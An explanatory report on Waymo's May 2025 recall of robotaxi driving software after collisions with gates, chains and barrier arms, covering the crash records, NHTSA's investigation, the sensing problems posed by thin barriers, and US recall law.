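# Waymo's May 2025 recall over collisions with gates and chains

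## The collisions with gates and chains, 2022 to April 2024

In May 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the driving software of 1,212 cars after 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. The collisions injured nobody, and the recall took no cars off the road. In US law a recall means reporting a safety-related defect and remedying it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the defect report that began the recall, every affected car had received the remedy, new software, by 26 December 2024. Federal investigators had cited seven of the 16 collisions in May 2024, and Waymo later told them of the other nine.

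### Waymo's service and the crash reports

Waymo One, the company's ride-hailing service, carries passengers in cars with no human driver. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2024) said its driverless fleet consisted of one model, the battery-electric Jaguar I-PACE. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the driving, controls each car. The recall concerns Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. It is a Level 4 system on the industry's scale, so it does all the driving within set limits, such as certain areas or weather, and needs no human ready to take over.

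The service was fairly small when the collisions began. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, counted 7.14 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to the end of October 2023. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the notice that opened the federal investigation in May 2024, put the number of fifth-generation vehicles at about 444. Two years later, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter about a separate recall, gave 3,871 units with the same system.

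The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls in the US. Its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) classes an automated driving system (ADS), including its software, as motor vehicle equipment. Driving software can therefore be legally defective on its own, just as a tyre can. The agency also cited a 1977 court ruling that the safety law is meant to prevent serious injuries before they occur, so repeated cases of scraped mirrors and damaged gates can concern it even if nobody is hurt.

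That order, the Standing General Order (SGO), is also why outsiders know about most of these collisions. It requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes that happen while an ADS is driving or just after. NHTSA defined "crash" broadly, as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. The 2021 version gave companies one day to report the more serious crashes, including any in which a vehicle was towed away, and let them report other ADS crashes monthly. NHTSA amended the order in 2023, after which "5-day" reports appear in the data.

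Because the reporting threshold was so low, the records include many minor collisions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, gave an example in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. The institute added that driverless cars carry expensive sensors that minor impacts can damage. Waymo reported several of the gate collisions as tow-aways, but these may not have been severe, because a driverless car with a broken side sensor may need a tow after a bump that a human driver would ignore.

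The companies write the crash narratives themselves. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data, warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that one crash may have several reports. The public version leaves out the exact day and the address. Companies may also claim that the software version and the narrative are confidential. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxi fleets, republishes the reports one by one in Waymo's wording.

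### Barriers that stood still

In three of the early collisions, a Waymo car drove into a stationary object. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-4363* describes the first. Shortly after nine one evening in December 2022, a car in a Phoenix parking lot slowed for a barrier arm, then drove forward, hit the arm and pushed it open. Waymo gave the speed as 11 mph. A tow truck took the car away.

The other two collisions involved chains. On a clear morning in November 2023, a car crossing a parking lot in Tempe, Arizona, touched a chain that hung across the entrance to another section of the lot. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6838* gives the car's speed as 2 mph, and the contact damaged the car. In April 2024, just after 11 p.m., a car in Santa Monica, California, hit a chain between two sections of a parking lot. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7729*, the car was turning left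 into the closed section at 4 mph, and the collision damaged both the car and the chain.

Under moderate braking (3 metres per second squared), a car travelling at 2 mph stops in about 13 centimetres, so lack of room to stop cannot explain the Tempe collision unless the car had braked late and 2 mph was its remaining speed. Waymo's account does not rule this out. Either the software did not register an obstacle until the last moment, or it registered one and the car kept going.

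### Gates that moved

In the other early collisions, the way was open or partly open when the car started through, and an automatic gate then closed on or against it.

The fastest collision happened at Central High School in Phoenix in October 2023. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6561*, a Waymo car was leaving the school's parking lot at 19 mph in the early afternoon when its passenger-side sensors and mirror struck a closing gate. The car was towed. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7058* describes a car that tried to enter an apartment complex in Scottsdale, Arizona, in January 2024 while the gate was closing. The car was moving at 10 mph and had almost cleared the gate when the gate hit its rear corner. It was also towed. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7308* covers a collision in Los Angeles in February 2024, at night and in rain. A car reached a gate that had just begun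 to close and brushed it with its right side at 8 mph.

In November 2023, a closing gate at an apartment complex in Tempe also touched the rear side sensors of a Waymo car travelling at 10 mph, according to Waymo's account in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6854*. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9192* describes a collision at a parking lot in Paradise Valley, Arizona, in April 2024. A Waymo car on its way to a pickup stopped outside a barrier arm. An SUV approached from inside and the arm rose. The Waymo car let the SUV out, then drove in through the same opening. The arm came down on the Waymo car while it was travelling at 5 mph, a risk human drivers also run when they tailgate through a barrier.

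The problem in these cases was mostly timing. A car 4.7 metres long takes slightly more than a second to pass a fixed point at 10 mph. A gate sliding shut at 30 centimetres a second (an assumed figure) travels about 30 centimetres in that time. If the car's nose clears the gate by less than that, the gate will hit the back of the car, which is roughly what happened in Scottsdale. Better detection of thin objects would do little to prevent this. The software has to detect that the gate is moving, predict where it will be a second later, and wait.

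### Which seven events NHTSA cited

Waymo wrote in its defect report that NHTSA had cited seven collisions with chains or gates, the earliest on 4 December 2022 and the latest on 25 April 2024. NHTSA cited them in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), a letter to Waymo dated 23 May 2024. The letter lists 31 incidents of several kinds, 20 of them by crash report number, but does not mark which seven involved gates or chains. Comparing the crash report numbers with the crash narratives identifies six of the seven.

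| Report | Month | Place | Barrier | Speed | On NHTSA's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30270-4363 | Dec 2022 | Phoenix | Barrier arm, closed | 11 mph | Yes |
| 30270-6561 | Oct 2023 | Phoenix | Gate, closing | 19 mph | Yes |
| 30270-6838 | Nov 2023 | Tempe | Hanging chain | 2 mph | Yes |
| 30270-6854 | Nov 2023 | Tempe | Gate, closing | 10 mph | No |
| 30270-7058 | Jan 2024 | Scottsdale | Gate, closing | 10 mph | Yes |
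| 30270-7308 | Feb 2024 | Los Angeles | Gate, starting to close | 8 mph | Yes |
| 30270-7729 | Apr 2024 | Santa Monica | Hanging chain | 4 mph | Yes |
| 30270-9192 | Apr 2024 | Paradise Valley | Barrier arm, coming down | 5 mph | No |

The first and last dates in the range are consistent with two of the collisions. Waymo first reported the Phoenix barrier arm collision on 5 December 2022, one day after the earliest date, and the Santa Monica chain collision is probably the event of 25 April 2024. The seventh event should be among the letter's other entries.

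Two collisions in the table are not on NHTSA's list, and the total of 16 may not include both. Waymo dated its nine additional collisions between 28 February and 11 December 2024. The collision with the Paradise Valley gate arm falls within that period and may be one of them. The Tempe gate collision of November 2023 is too early for the nine and is not among NHTSA's seven, so it appears to be outside the 16, although it closely resembles the Scottsdale collision that NHTSA cited. Waymo reported the Paradise Valley collision only in November 2024, after hearing that the gate had been damaged. Under the SGO's definition, an impact that damages nothing is not a crash.

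These collisions were rare per mile. At most three of the seven occurred during the 7.14 million driverless miles that Kusano and colleagues studied. But most of those miles contained no chain or gate, so the rate is weak evidence of how well the cars handled them. Judging that would require knowing how many barriers the cars encountered without hitting them, which crash records do not show.

### Why thin barriers are difficult

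Waymo has not published the cause of these collisions. Its defect report leaves the cause field blank and attributes the collisions only to how the ADS detected or responded to the objects. The explanation that follows is general engineering with illustrative numbers, not a diagnosis of Waymo's cars.

The first difficulty is with the laser scanner, or lidar, which sends out pulses of light and times the reflections. Each reflection becomes one point in a three-dimensional picture. A common design stacks its beams one above another and sweeps them around the car. Anything that fits between two neighbouring beams returns no points.

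Take a scanner with 64 beams over a vertical field of about 27 degrees, the published layout of Velodyne's HDL-64E, a sensor that many research cars carried in the 2010s. There are 63 gaps between the beams, each of about 0.43 degrees. At 20 metres the vertical distance from one beam to the next is

20 m × tan(0.43°) ≈ 0.15 m, or 15 centimetres.

If the chain's links are 2.5 centimetres across, the gap between beams is six times the width of the chain, and a beam has roughly a one in six chance of hitting a level chain in a given sweep. An adult 1.7 metres tall at the same distance intercepts about 11 beams. Real chains sag, so a beam will often cross one somewhere along its length, but that may yield only a few scattered points. As the car moves forward, the points can disappear in one sweep and return in the next. Software that filters out rain, dust and exhaust fumes may discard those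 points too.

The gap narrows as the car gets closer, and in this example it matches the width of the chain at about 3.3 metres. With the same moderate braking as before, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 19 mph but only about half a metre from 4 mph, so sparse laser returns could explain a fast collision with a chain much more easily than the two slow ones on record. The real gaps will differ, because Waymo's cars carry several lidars of the company's own design, together with cameras and radar.

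Cameras have finer resolution, but a chain still takes up very little of the image. At 20 metres the same chain spans about 0.07 degrees, which makes it about two pixels thick in an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees. Grey metal may barely stand out against grey asphalt, particularly at night. People can infer that the way is closed from two posts with something hung between them, even if the chain itself is hard to see. In its May 2024 letter, NHTSA wrote that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", but it was referring to its whole list of 31, which also included parked vehicles.

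A stored map can make matters worse. Driverless cars like Waymo's compare sensor readings with a detailed map made in advance, which helps with permanent features such as kerbs and lane lines. But a chain may go up at closing time and come down in the morning. If it was down on the day of the mapping, the map shows an open aisle and the route runs through it. NHTSA evidently had this possibility in mind when it asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), sent in June, how the company limits the effect of traffic control devices that are moved after the mapping. NHTSA counted gates and chains on private property among those devices, alongside signs and signals, thus treating a chain as an instruction to keep out as well as an object to avoid hitting.

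The last step is the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, which has to act on uncertain evidence. If it brakes for every faint line of points, the car will stop for steam, drifting plastic bags and overhanging twigs, and the driver behind may run into it. If it brakes only on strong evidence, the car will sometimes drive into a real chain. Barrier arms and gates add a further problem, because many of them open only when a car comes close. The car should often slow down and then creep forward at a barrier that is about to rise, but not at one that will stay shut.

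The Phoenix collision of December 2022 looks like a mistake of this last kind. Waymo said the car slowed for the arm, so the system had presumably detected something there. It more likely failed to recognise that the arm was still down, or to decide to wait until it rose.

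## The federal investigation and the software fix, May to December 2024

On 13 May 2024, less than three weeks after the last of the seven collisions, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) opened preliminary evaluation PE24016 of Waymo's fifth-generation ADS.

A preliminary evaluation is the first formal stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA staff collect reports and question the manufacturer, then close the case if the problem doesn't need more work. If it does, they can upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, a longer stage that may include the agency's own tests and inspections. NHTSA can then ask for a recall and, if the manufacturer refuses, formally find a defect and order one. Few cases reach an order, because a manufacturer may recall its product at any point and usually does so first. PE24016 was still a preliminary evaluation when NHTSA closed it in July 2025 without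 further action, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

### What NHTSA set out to examine

The opening notice, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), reported 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, and no injuries. Besides hitting gates and chains, Waymo cars had hit parked vehicles, driven in opposing lanes with oncoming traffic nearby and entered construction zones. NHTSA understood that the ADS had been driving throughout each incident, except in some cases where a test driver was on board and the system disengaged just beforehand. The agency planned to examine how the ADS responded to traffic control devices, such as signs and signals, and how well it avoided stationary and "semi-stationary" objects.

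NHTSA's estimate of 444 vehicles matched the number in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the February filing for the company's first recall. That recall came after two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck pulled it backwards. NHTSA probably reused the February figure, which was out of date by May. Waymo counted 672 vehicles a few weeks later.

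NHTSA opened at least four investigations of automated or partly automated driving within a month that spring, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Waymo Self-Driving Tech After Crashes*. One concerned Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system, after two freeway crashes that killed three people. Waymo responded to NHTSA's investigation of its vehicles by promising to keep working with the agency, and said it was providing more than 50,000 trips a week.

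### The letter of 23 May

Ten days after opening the case, NHTSA sent Waymo its first information request and added nine incidents to the original 22. Three of the nine came from crash reports and six from posts and videos online. The Standing General Order covers crashes, so Waymo did not have to report a car that drove on the wrong side of the road without crashing, and NHTSA relied partly on bystanders' videos for such incidents. The full list included a car in San Francisco that drove in the opposing lane while overtaking vulnerable road users, and one in Phoenix that repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree.

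For each incident, NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact hardware and software versions and a brief explanation of the ADS decisions that led to the collision or possible violation. It also asked for video from 30 seconds before each impact until the event ended, including any video of staff assisting the car remotely. Waymo also had to supply a synchronised reconstruction showing the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. For a chain collision, the reconstruction could show whether the planned path ran through the chain. Where the video did not explain the car's behaviour, NHTSA also requested views of what the system perceived. Together, these views and the reconstruction could help distinguish a failure to detect the chain from a failure to stop for it.

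In the same letter, NHTSA said the cars had hit some objects that a "competent driver" would be expected to avoid. The agency did not define the term or say which incidents it meant. It added that a number of the incidents had happened near other road users, including pedestrians.

The comparison with a competent driver applies to each collision, so a fleet could crash less often per mile than human drivers and still fall short by hitting a chain that almost any person would have seen. A competent driver should notice a barrier arm that is plainly down but might well hit one that drops without warning, so the standard fits some of the barrier collisions better than others. Waymo later discussed with NHTSA how to judge comparative risk, a question that bears on the 2025 recall.

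### The utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. It was the last incident on NHTSA's list and was two days old when the agency listed it. NHTSA cited a YouTube video because the crash had no report number yet.

In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that together could cause such a collision:

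- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface where the car could drive.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

Waymo did not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. Setting the score too low for a solid pole would be dangerous. The software might also underrate a thin chain, though Waymo has not said that the score played any part in the chain collisions.

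Waymo updated the software and the map. By the time it filed a recall on 10 June, all 672 affected vehicles had both updates.

### The letter of 11 June

The next day, NHTSA sent a broader request, which covered every known case of certain kinds of behaviour since July 2021 instead of only listed incidents. One kind was contact with a stationary object that caused damage or "could reasonably lead to" it. The request therefore also covered harmless bumps that Waymo had never had to report.

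The list also included unauthorised driving on private property. NHTSA counted gates and chains there as traffic control devices, so a car that ignored a chain could be at fault even if it caused no damage. By the time the case closed, the agency had 367 reports, 109 of them involving crashes, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each area from July 2021 to June 2024, separated by whether a human supervisor was on board. It also asked for incident counts in the same categories, which would let it calculate incident rates.

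NHTSA also required Waymo to give its own assessment of each type of behaviour, including how the system failed and what risk this posed, and to hand over related tests and simulations. Waymo had to explain how its cars detected gated properties and how it made sure they were authorised to drive there. NHTSA requested details of every relevant design change since March 2020, including the reason for it and the software versions before and after, and of any changes that might reach the cars within the next 120 days.

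The first set of answers was due on 11 June and the second on 6 August. If Waymo failed to answer fully and on time, it risked fines of up to $27,168 a day for each violation, capped at about $135.8 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that cap, so the fines alone were a modest threat to a company owned by Alphabet. NHTSA could also seek an injunction in court.

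Waymo's answers do not appear to be public. The rules let a company request confidential treatment for business information and supply a redacted version for publication.

### The software release of 7 November

According to Waymo's 2025 defect report, its internal safety processes had identified collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers as "an area for improvement" before NHTSA opened its investigation, and software updates were already in progress. This is plausible, since the first of the cited collisions had happened 17 months earlier. But Waymo did not say when it identified the problem or began the work, and it wrote this account a year after the investigation opened, when it had an interest in appearing prompt.

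The work continued through the summer and autumn and culminated in the driverless software release of 7 November 2024. Waymo's wording implies that earlier releases contained some of the improvements. The dates in its three defect reports show how differently this fix proceeded from the other two:

| Problem | First collision cited | Software release | Fix on all affected cars | Vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
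| Towed pickup | 11 Dec 2023 | 20 Dec 2023 | 12 Jan 2024 | 444 |
| Utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 672 |
| Gates and chains | 4 Dec 2022 | 7 Nov 2024 | 26 Dec 2024 | 1,212 |

Waymo released software for the towed pickup and the utility pole within nine days of the first collision. For gates and chains, the final release came 23 months after the first collision that NHTSA cited. The fix may have taken longer partly because barriers come in many forms and some of them move, while the pickup and the pole were narrow problems. Waymo may also have considered the barrier collisions less urgent. The rollout of the gate and chain software took 49 days, compared with five days for the pole software. A gradual rollout gives a company time to catch new faults before they reach every car, but Waymo has not explained the pace.

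Waymo has not published what the new software does differently. The cars might be better at detecting thin objects or predicting how gates move, or they might wait longer before driving through. For the utility pole, Waymo named a map update as part of the remedy, but for the barriers it named only software. That suggests the main change was in how the cars detect or respond to barriers, not in marking known chains on the map. Waymo says the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but has given no percentage, test results or number of barriers encountered before and after.

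### The nine further collisions

While this work was under way, Waymo told NHTSA about nine more barrier collisions between 28 February and 11 December 2024, which it did not list in the defect report. The public crash reports omit the exact day, so matching the collisions to them is tentative. Six reports fit well, including the one about the barrier arm that hit a car in Paradise Valley in April as it came down.

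In another collision, at 8:25 on a clear morning in May, a car turned left into a parking lot at Arizona State University in Tempe and hit a chain hanging at the entrance. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7936* gives the speed as 3 mph. As in the two earlier chain collisions, the car was moving so slowly that it probably had enough room to stop, and darkness was not a factor.

Three reports concern gates in the Phoenix area:

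- In May, a partly open gate touched the side of a car that was entering a driveway in Phoenix at 2 mph to drop off a passenger, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7877*. A tow truck removed the car.
- In August, a car at a Scottsdale apartment complex began to pass a closing gate. It steered left and slowed, but the gate still touched its front right sensor at 1 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8357* also records a tow.
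- Later in the public sequence of reports, but also in August, a gate at a Scottsdale residential community closed on a car travelling at 10 mph and struck both passenger-side doors, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8602*.

The apartment collision is the most informative of these because the car evidently detected the gate and reacted to it, so better detection alone might not have helped. The vehicle identifiers in the data also show that the Phoenix driveway and residential community incidents involved the same car.

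Three other reports, all from Platform Aeronaut, are weaker matches. *Report 30270-9169* describes a car in Tempe that hit a partly fallen construction fence at 12 mph in February. The month fits the start of Waymo's date range, but a fallen fence is not much like a gate. *Report 30270-8152* describes a car in San Francisco that struck a portable metal barrier at 3 mph in June and kept pushing it around a corner, where the barrier damaged three parked postal vans and two cars. *Report 30270-8661* describes a folding barricade in Tempe that lay flat until a car drove over it in September, then sprang open against the car's side.

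These three bring the total to nine, which matches Waymo's count, but that may be a coincidence. NHTSA had also asked about contacts that caused no damage, so some of Waymo's nine may not be in the crash data.

The sixth good match happened in Los Angeles in December, after Waymo had begun rolling out the new software to its fleet. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9561*, a Waymo car stopped at a closed gate arm, which then rose to let another vehicle through. The Waymo car tried to follow at 4 mph, and the arm came down on its front. Almost the same thing had happened in Paradise Valley eight months earlier. If this was the 11 December collision, it happened 15 days before the rollout finished, so the car may have had either version of the software. The collision would be another example of the defect if the car had the old version, but if it had the new one, the collision would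 mean that the fix did not reliably stop cars from following another vehicle through a gate that had opened for that vehicle.

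## The recall of May 2025 and what the law required

Waymo filed the recall on 12 May 2025, 137 days after it finished installing the new software. The filing therefore did not change how the cars drove, but it put the defect on the public record and helped end NHTSA's investigation.

### What Waymo reported

In the product field of its Part 573 report, Waymo entered its fifth-generation ADS software "prior to the 11/7/2024 driverless software release", with production dates from 17 March 2022 to 7 November 2024. The recall therefore covers only older versions of that software.

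Some press accounts of the recall were misleading or inaccurate. Geek News Central's *Waymo recalls 1200 self driving vehicles in US after minor colissions* (2025), which relayed a Reuters story, described the 1,212 cars as operating on fifth-generation software, and a reader could easily conclude that the current software was faulty. Benzinga's *Alphabet's Waymo Cleared As NHTSA Closes 14-Month Robotaxi Safety Probe* misdated the recall to May 2024, when NHTSA opened the investigation.

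Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the 1,212 cars had the defect, because every car had run the affected software. In a recall of a mechanical part, the share can be much lower if only one batch was bad. A car with the defect would not necessarily hit a gate. There were 16 collisions over two years, or about one for every 76 cars.

Waymo had more than 1,500 cars on the road when it filed, according to Geek News Central. The company did not explain why the recall covered fewer, but the recall's scope probably accounts for the difference. Cars that joined the fleet with the November release or a later one never ran the recalled versions. Waymo also excluded systems on vehicles that cannot operate without a driver.

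Waymo's brief description of the defect attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the ADS responded to the detection. That covers most of the ways a driving system could hit a barrier. Waymo gave no more specific cause and named no federal safety standard that the software had violated. US law treats defects separately from violations of safety standards, so a defect recall doesn't require a violation.

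### Why driving software counts as equipment

Waymo filed the recall on NHTSA's form for equipment rather than vehicles, so the recall number, 25E-034, contains an E. Waymo built the system that drives the cars, which were made by Jaguar. In NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013), an edition of the federal vehicle safety statute, "motor vehicle equipment" includes any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally manufactured, as well as similar parts made or sold as replacements, improvements or additions. In non-binding guidance on automated driving, NHTSA (2016) also counted later software updates as equipment.

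The classification helps determine who has to act. Part 573 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), makes a vehicle's manufacturer responsible for original equipment, meaning whatever was on the vehicle when its first purchaser received it. The maker of anything added later is responsible for that product. If Waymo fitted its system after taking delivery of the Jaguars, the duty fell on Waymo. The company did not spell out this reasoning.

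Part 573 applies to vehicles and equipment that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer". Waymo owns all the affected cars and decides what software they run, so a lawyer could argue that the software never left Waymo's control. The counterargument would be that the cars were carrying the public on public roads. Waymo did not raise the issue in its report, and NHTSA processed the filing as a recall in the usual way.

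### What makes a fault a safety-related defect

The statute defines a defect almost circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material", so the courts have had to decide what counts as one. NHTSA summarised the main rulings in its 2016 guidance. Under a 1975 decision about wheels on General Motors trucks, a product is defective if it has a "significant number of failures in normal operation". That number must be more than trivial but need not be a large share of the total. Courts also consider how often comparable parts fail, how important the part is to safe operation and how much harm a failure does.

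A manufacturer must act on a defect only if the defect also creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In general, this means the defect is likely to cause a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths in the future. If the hazard is grave, such as an engine fire, even a very small number is enough.

Sixteen collisions in normal driving are hard to dismiss as trivial. It is less clear whether the risk was unreasonable, since nobody was hurt and most of the documented collisions happened at low speed. But the car at the Phoenix high school was traveling at 19 mph when it hit the gate, and Waymo acknowledged in its report that such collisions may increase the risk of injury.

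The recall could proceed with the cause field blank. NHTSA can establish a defect from a product's record of failures without an engineering explanation, and Part 573 does not require the filing to include a root cause. Without one, however, outsiders cannot tell from the filing whether the new software fixed the underlying fault or only made failures rarer.

Waymo had to report the risk even though it had already removed it. NHTSA had explained this duty in an earlier case. In 2021 Tesla updated Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to recognise parked emergency vehicles better, but filed no recall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that any manufacturer whose over-the-air update mitigates a safety defect must also file a recall notice on time. Without this rule, a company with wireless updates could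 leave most of its software defects unreported by fixing them quickly.

Usually the manufacturer decides whether a safety defect exists. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, it must notify the government once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect relates to safety. NHTSA can order a recall only after publishing an initial decision and letting the manufacturer argue against it. A manufacturer that considers its defect inconsequential can apply for an exemption, but Waymo's report mentions no plan to do so. Waymo's Safety Board made the decision on 1 May 2025 "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations", and with that wording the company acknowledged a duty to report but conceded little about the danger.

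### The dates and the five-day rule

A manufacturer must report a defect within five working days after it or NHTSA determines that the defect is related to safety. Waymo's Safety Board made its decision on Thursday 1 May 2025. The five days ended on Thursday 8 May, and the report lists its submission date as Monday 12 May, the seventh working day.

That doesn't establish that Waymo was late. The period starts when the defect is determined to relate to safety, and Waymo gave only the date it decided to conduct a recall, which may have been different. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), the letter in which the agency acknowledged the recall on 13 May, contains no complaint about timing.

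The months before 1 May matter because NHTSA, in its letter to Tesla, took the position that the deadline can run from the time when a manufacturer should have known of a safety defect. Under that position, a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its decision. Waymo knew about the collisions and had finished the repair by 26 December, but it could have known about the problem without knowing that it was legally a safety-related defect. During this period Waymo was discussing with NHTSA how to assess the risk of autonomous vehicles, so the legal status of the collisions may have been unsettled. For the utility pole recall in 2024, Waymo filed four days after the last car received its update.

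### Which duties remained

Once a manufacturer has reported a safety defect, it must notify owners and provide a free remedy. The U.S. Code allows it to repair the product, replace it or refund the price. The notice must describe the defect and the risk, tell owners how and when to get the remedy, and explain how to complain if they do not get it. The envelope must have the words "SAFETY RECALL NOTICE" in capitals, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2022). In January 2025, NHTSA's *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025) proposed requiring electronic notices in addition to first-class mail.

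These rules assume that the manufacturer and the owner are different people, and that the owner has to do something. Waymo's recall avoided several problems that can arise with privately owned cars. Private owners may ignore the letter, never receive it or sell the car, so NHTSA can order a second notice if too few of them respond. An over-the-air update removes the trip to the workshop, but a privately owned car may be out of contact, or its owner may put off the installation.

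| | Workshop recall | Over-the-air recall of private cars | Waymo's recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report to NHTSA | Required | Required | Filed 12 May 2025 |
| Notice to owners | Required | Required | None, as Waymo owns the cars |
| What the owner does | Takes the car in | Sometimes has to accept the update | Nothing further |
| Repair | After the notice, as owners come in | Before or after the notice | Complete before the filing |
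| Who pays | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Waymo, as manufacturer and owner |
| Progress reports | Required | Required | NHTSA sent a reminder, but no repairs remained |
| Ban on sale before repair | Applies | Applies | Applies, but no car still had the defect |

The text of the rule on owner notices is stricter than Waymo's approach. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification pursuant to a manufacturer's decision* requires a manufacturer that files a Part 573 report to notify owners unless NHTSA exempts it. Waymo wrote that no notice was necessary because it owned every car and had repaired them all, and NHTSA did not ask for an owner letter in its acknowledgement. But NHTSA (2026) did ask for a draft owner letter when Waymo filed a later recall before a final remedy existed, so the completed repair may have mattered as much as the ownership.

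NHTSA's acknowledgement still listed some standard duties. Waymo had to send the agency copies of any communications about the recall that went to more than one recipient, and it could not sell the recalled product without the remedy. NHTSA also reminded Waymo to file eight quarterly progress reports, starting after the quarter in which it notified purchasers. Waymo had no purchasers to notify, so it is unclear when the first report was due or what new information the reports could have provided.

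In all of these cases, the law does not require anyone to individually notify a robotaxi's riders or people standing near the gate, even though they are the ones at risk. In an ordinary recall, the owner who receives the notice is often also the person at risk. NHTSA can require a public announcement if it considers one necessary for safety. Otherwise, riders and bystanders depend on the recall record and the press to learn about a recall.

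### Whether "recall" is the right word

To most people, a recall means returning a product. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained in 2023 that the word was anachronistic for an over-the-air update. His complaint is stronger in Waymo's case, because the cars had been running the new software since December when Geek News Central reported in May 2025 that Waymo "is recalling" more than 1,200 vehicles to update them. Recall totals can also mislead, because they count a finished software repair the same way as a brake fault that owners still have to get fixed. Companies that expect such headlines about recalls might become slower to classify problems as defects.

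The main argument for the recall is the disclosure and oversight that come with it. Waymo's report is the public source for the date of the fix, the number of cars and the nine further collisions that the company disclosed to NHTSA. The crash records alone do not show which collisions Waymo regards as part of the same problem. If cars keep hitting chains after the recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate. A manufacturer that fails to report a safety defect also risks civil penalties, whereas a blog post about a software improvement would be voluntary.

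These arguments are compatible. The statute's central duties are to notify and to remedy, and they would still apply if recalls were called something else. Some of the confusion can also be avoided while keeping the current name. NHTSA's acknowledgement gave the date by which Waymo had repaired every car, and CBS News reported it. A headline that called it a completed software recall would have been accurate. Dropping the filing because the repair was finished would do much more harm than keeping the awkward word.

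### One behaviour or the whole record

The other dispute is about what NHTSA should measure. The agency examined particular behaviours and asked whether a competent driver would have avoided the collision, while Waymo prefers to point to its overall record. In its statement on the recall, quoted in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update*, the company cited a reduction in injuries over tens of millions of driverless miles. It also disclosed "ongoing discussions" with NHTSA about comparative risk, but did not say what either side had proposed.

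In a study published in July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. These results apply only to the driverless operation the institute studied.

On this evidence, a regulator that kept the cars off the road over each odd mistake could cause more injuries than it prevented. The law leaves some room for this argument because it prohibits only unreasonable risk, and NHTSA acknowledged in 2016 that manufacturers do not have to build vehicles that "never fail". Courts have compared failure rates with those of peer vehicles, but a human driver is not a peer vehicle, and the guidance does not suggest that a good overall record excuses a specific defect.

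Single behaviours are also worth examining because a fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it, whereas a human driver's misjudgement of a chain is limited to that driver. The company can also correct the fault in every car at once. An average over millions of miles of ordinary streets is a poor measure of how the cars handle the few metres in front of a chain, and many bumps against gates would be too minor to appear in a comparison of reportable crashes. The average may also become harder to obtain. The institute warned that its method, which relies on people coding crash narratives, is unsustainable as fleets grow.

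Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is the better way to judge whether they should be on the road at all, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether Waymo should fix and report a particular fault, especially when the company was already preparing a software release that fixes it. The fleet lost no time on the road because of the recall, so no one had to choose between fixing the fault and keeping the cars in service. A defect with no ready fix would be harder, because NHTSA might then have to weigh the fault against the injuries that a smaller service would fail to prevent.

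### The end of the investigation

NHTSA closed PE24016 on 25 July 2025, 14 months after opening it and ten weeks after the recall. Reuters reported that the agency cited its data analysis and two recalls, one for the barriers and one for the utility pole. One of the 109 crashes in the wider inquiry caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. That crash was not one of the 16 barrier collisions, if Waymo's account of them is right.

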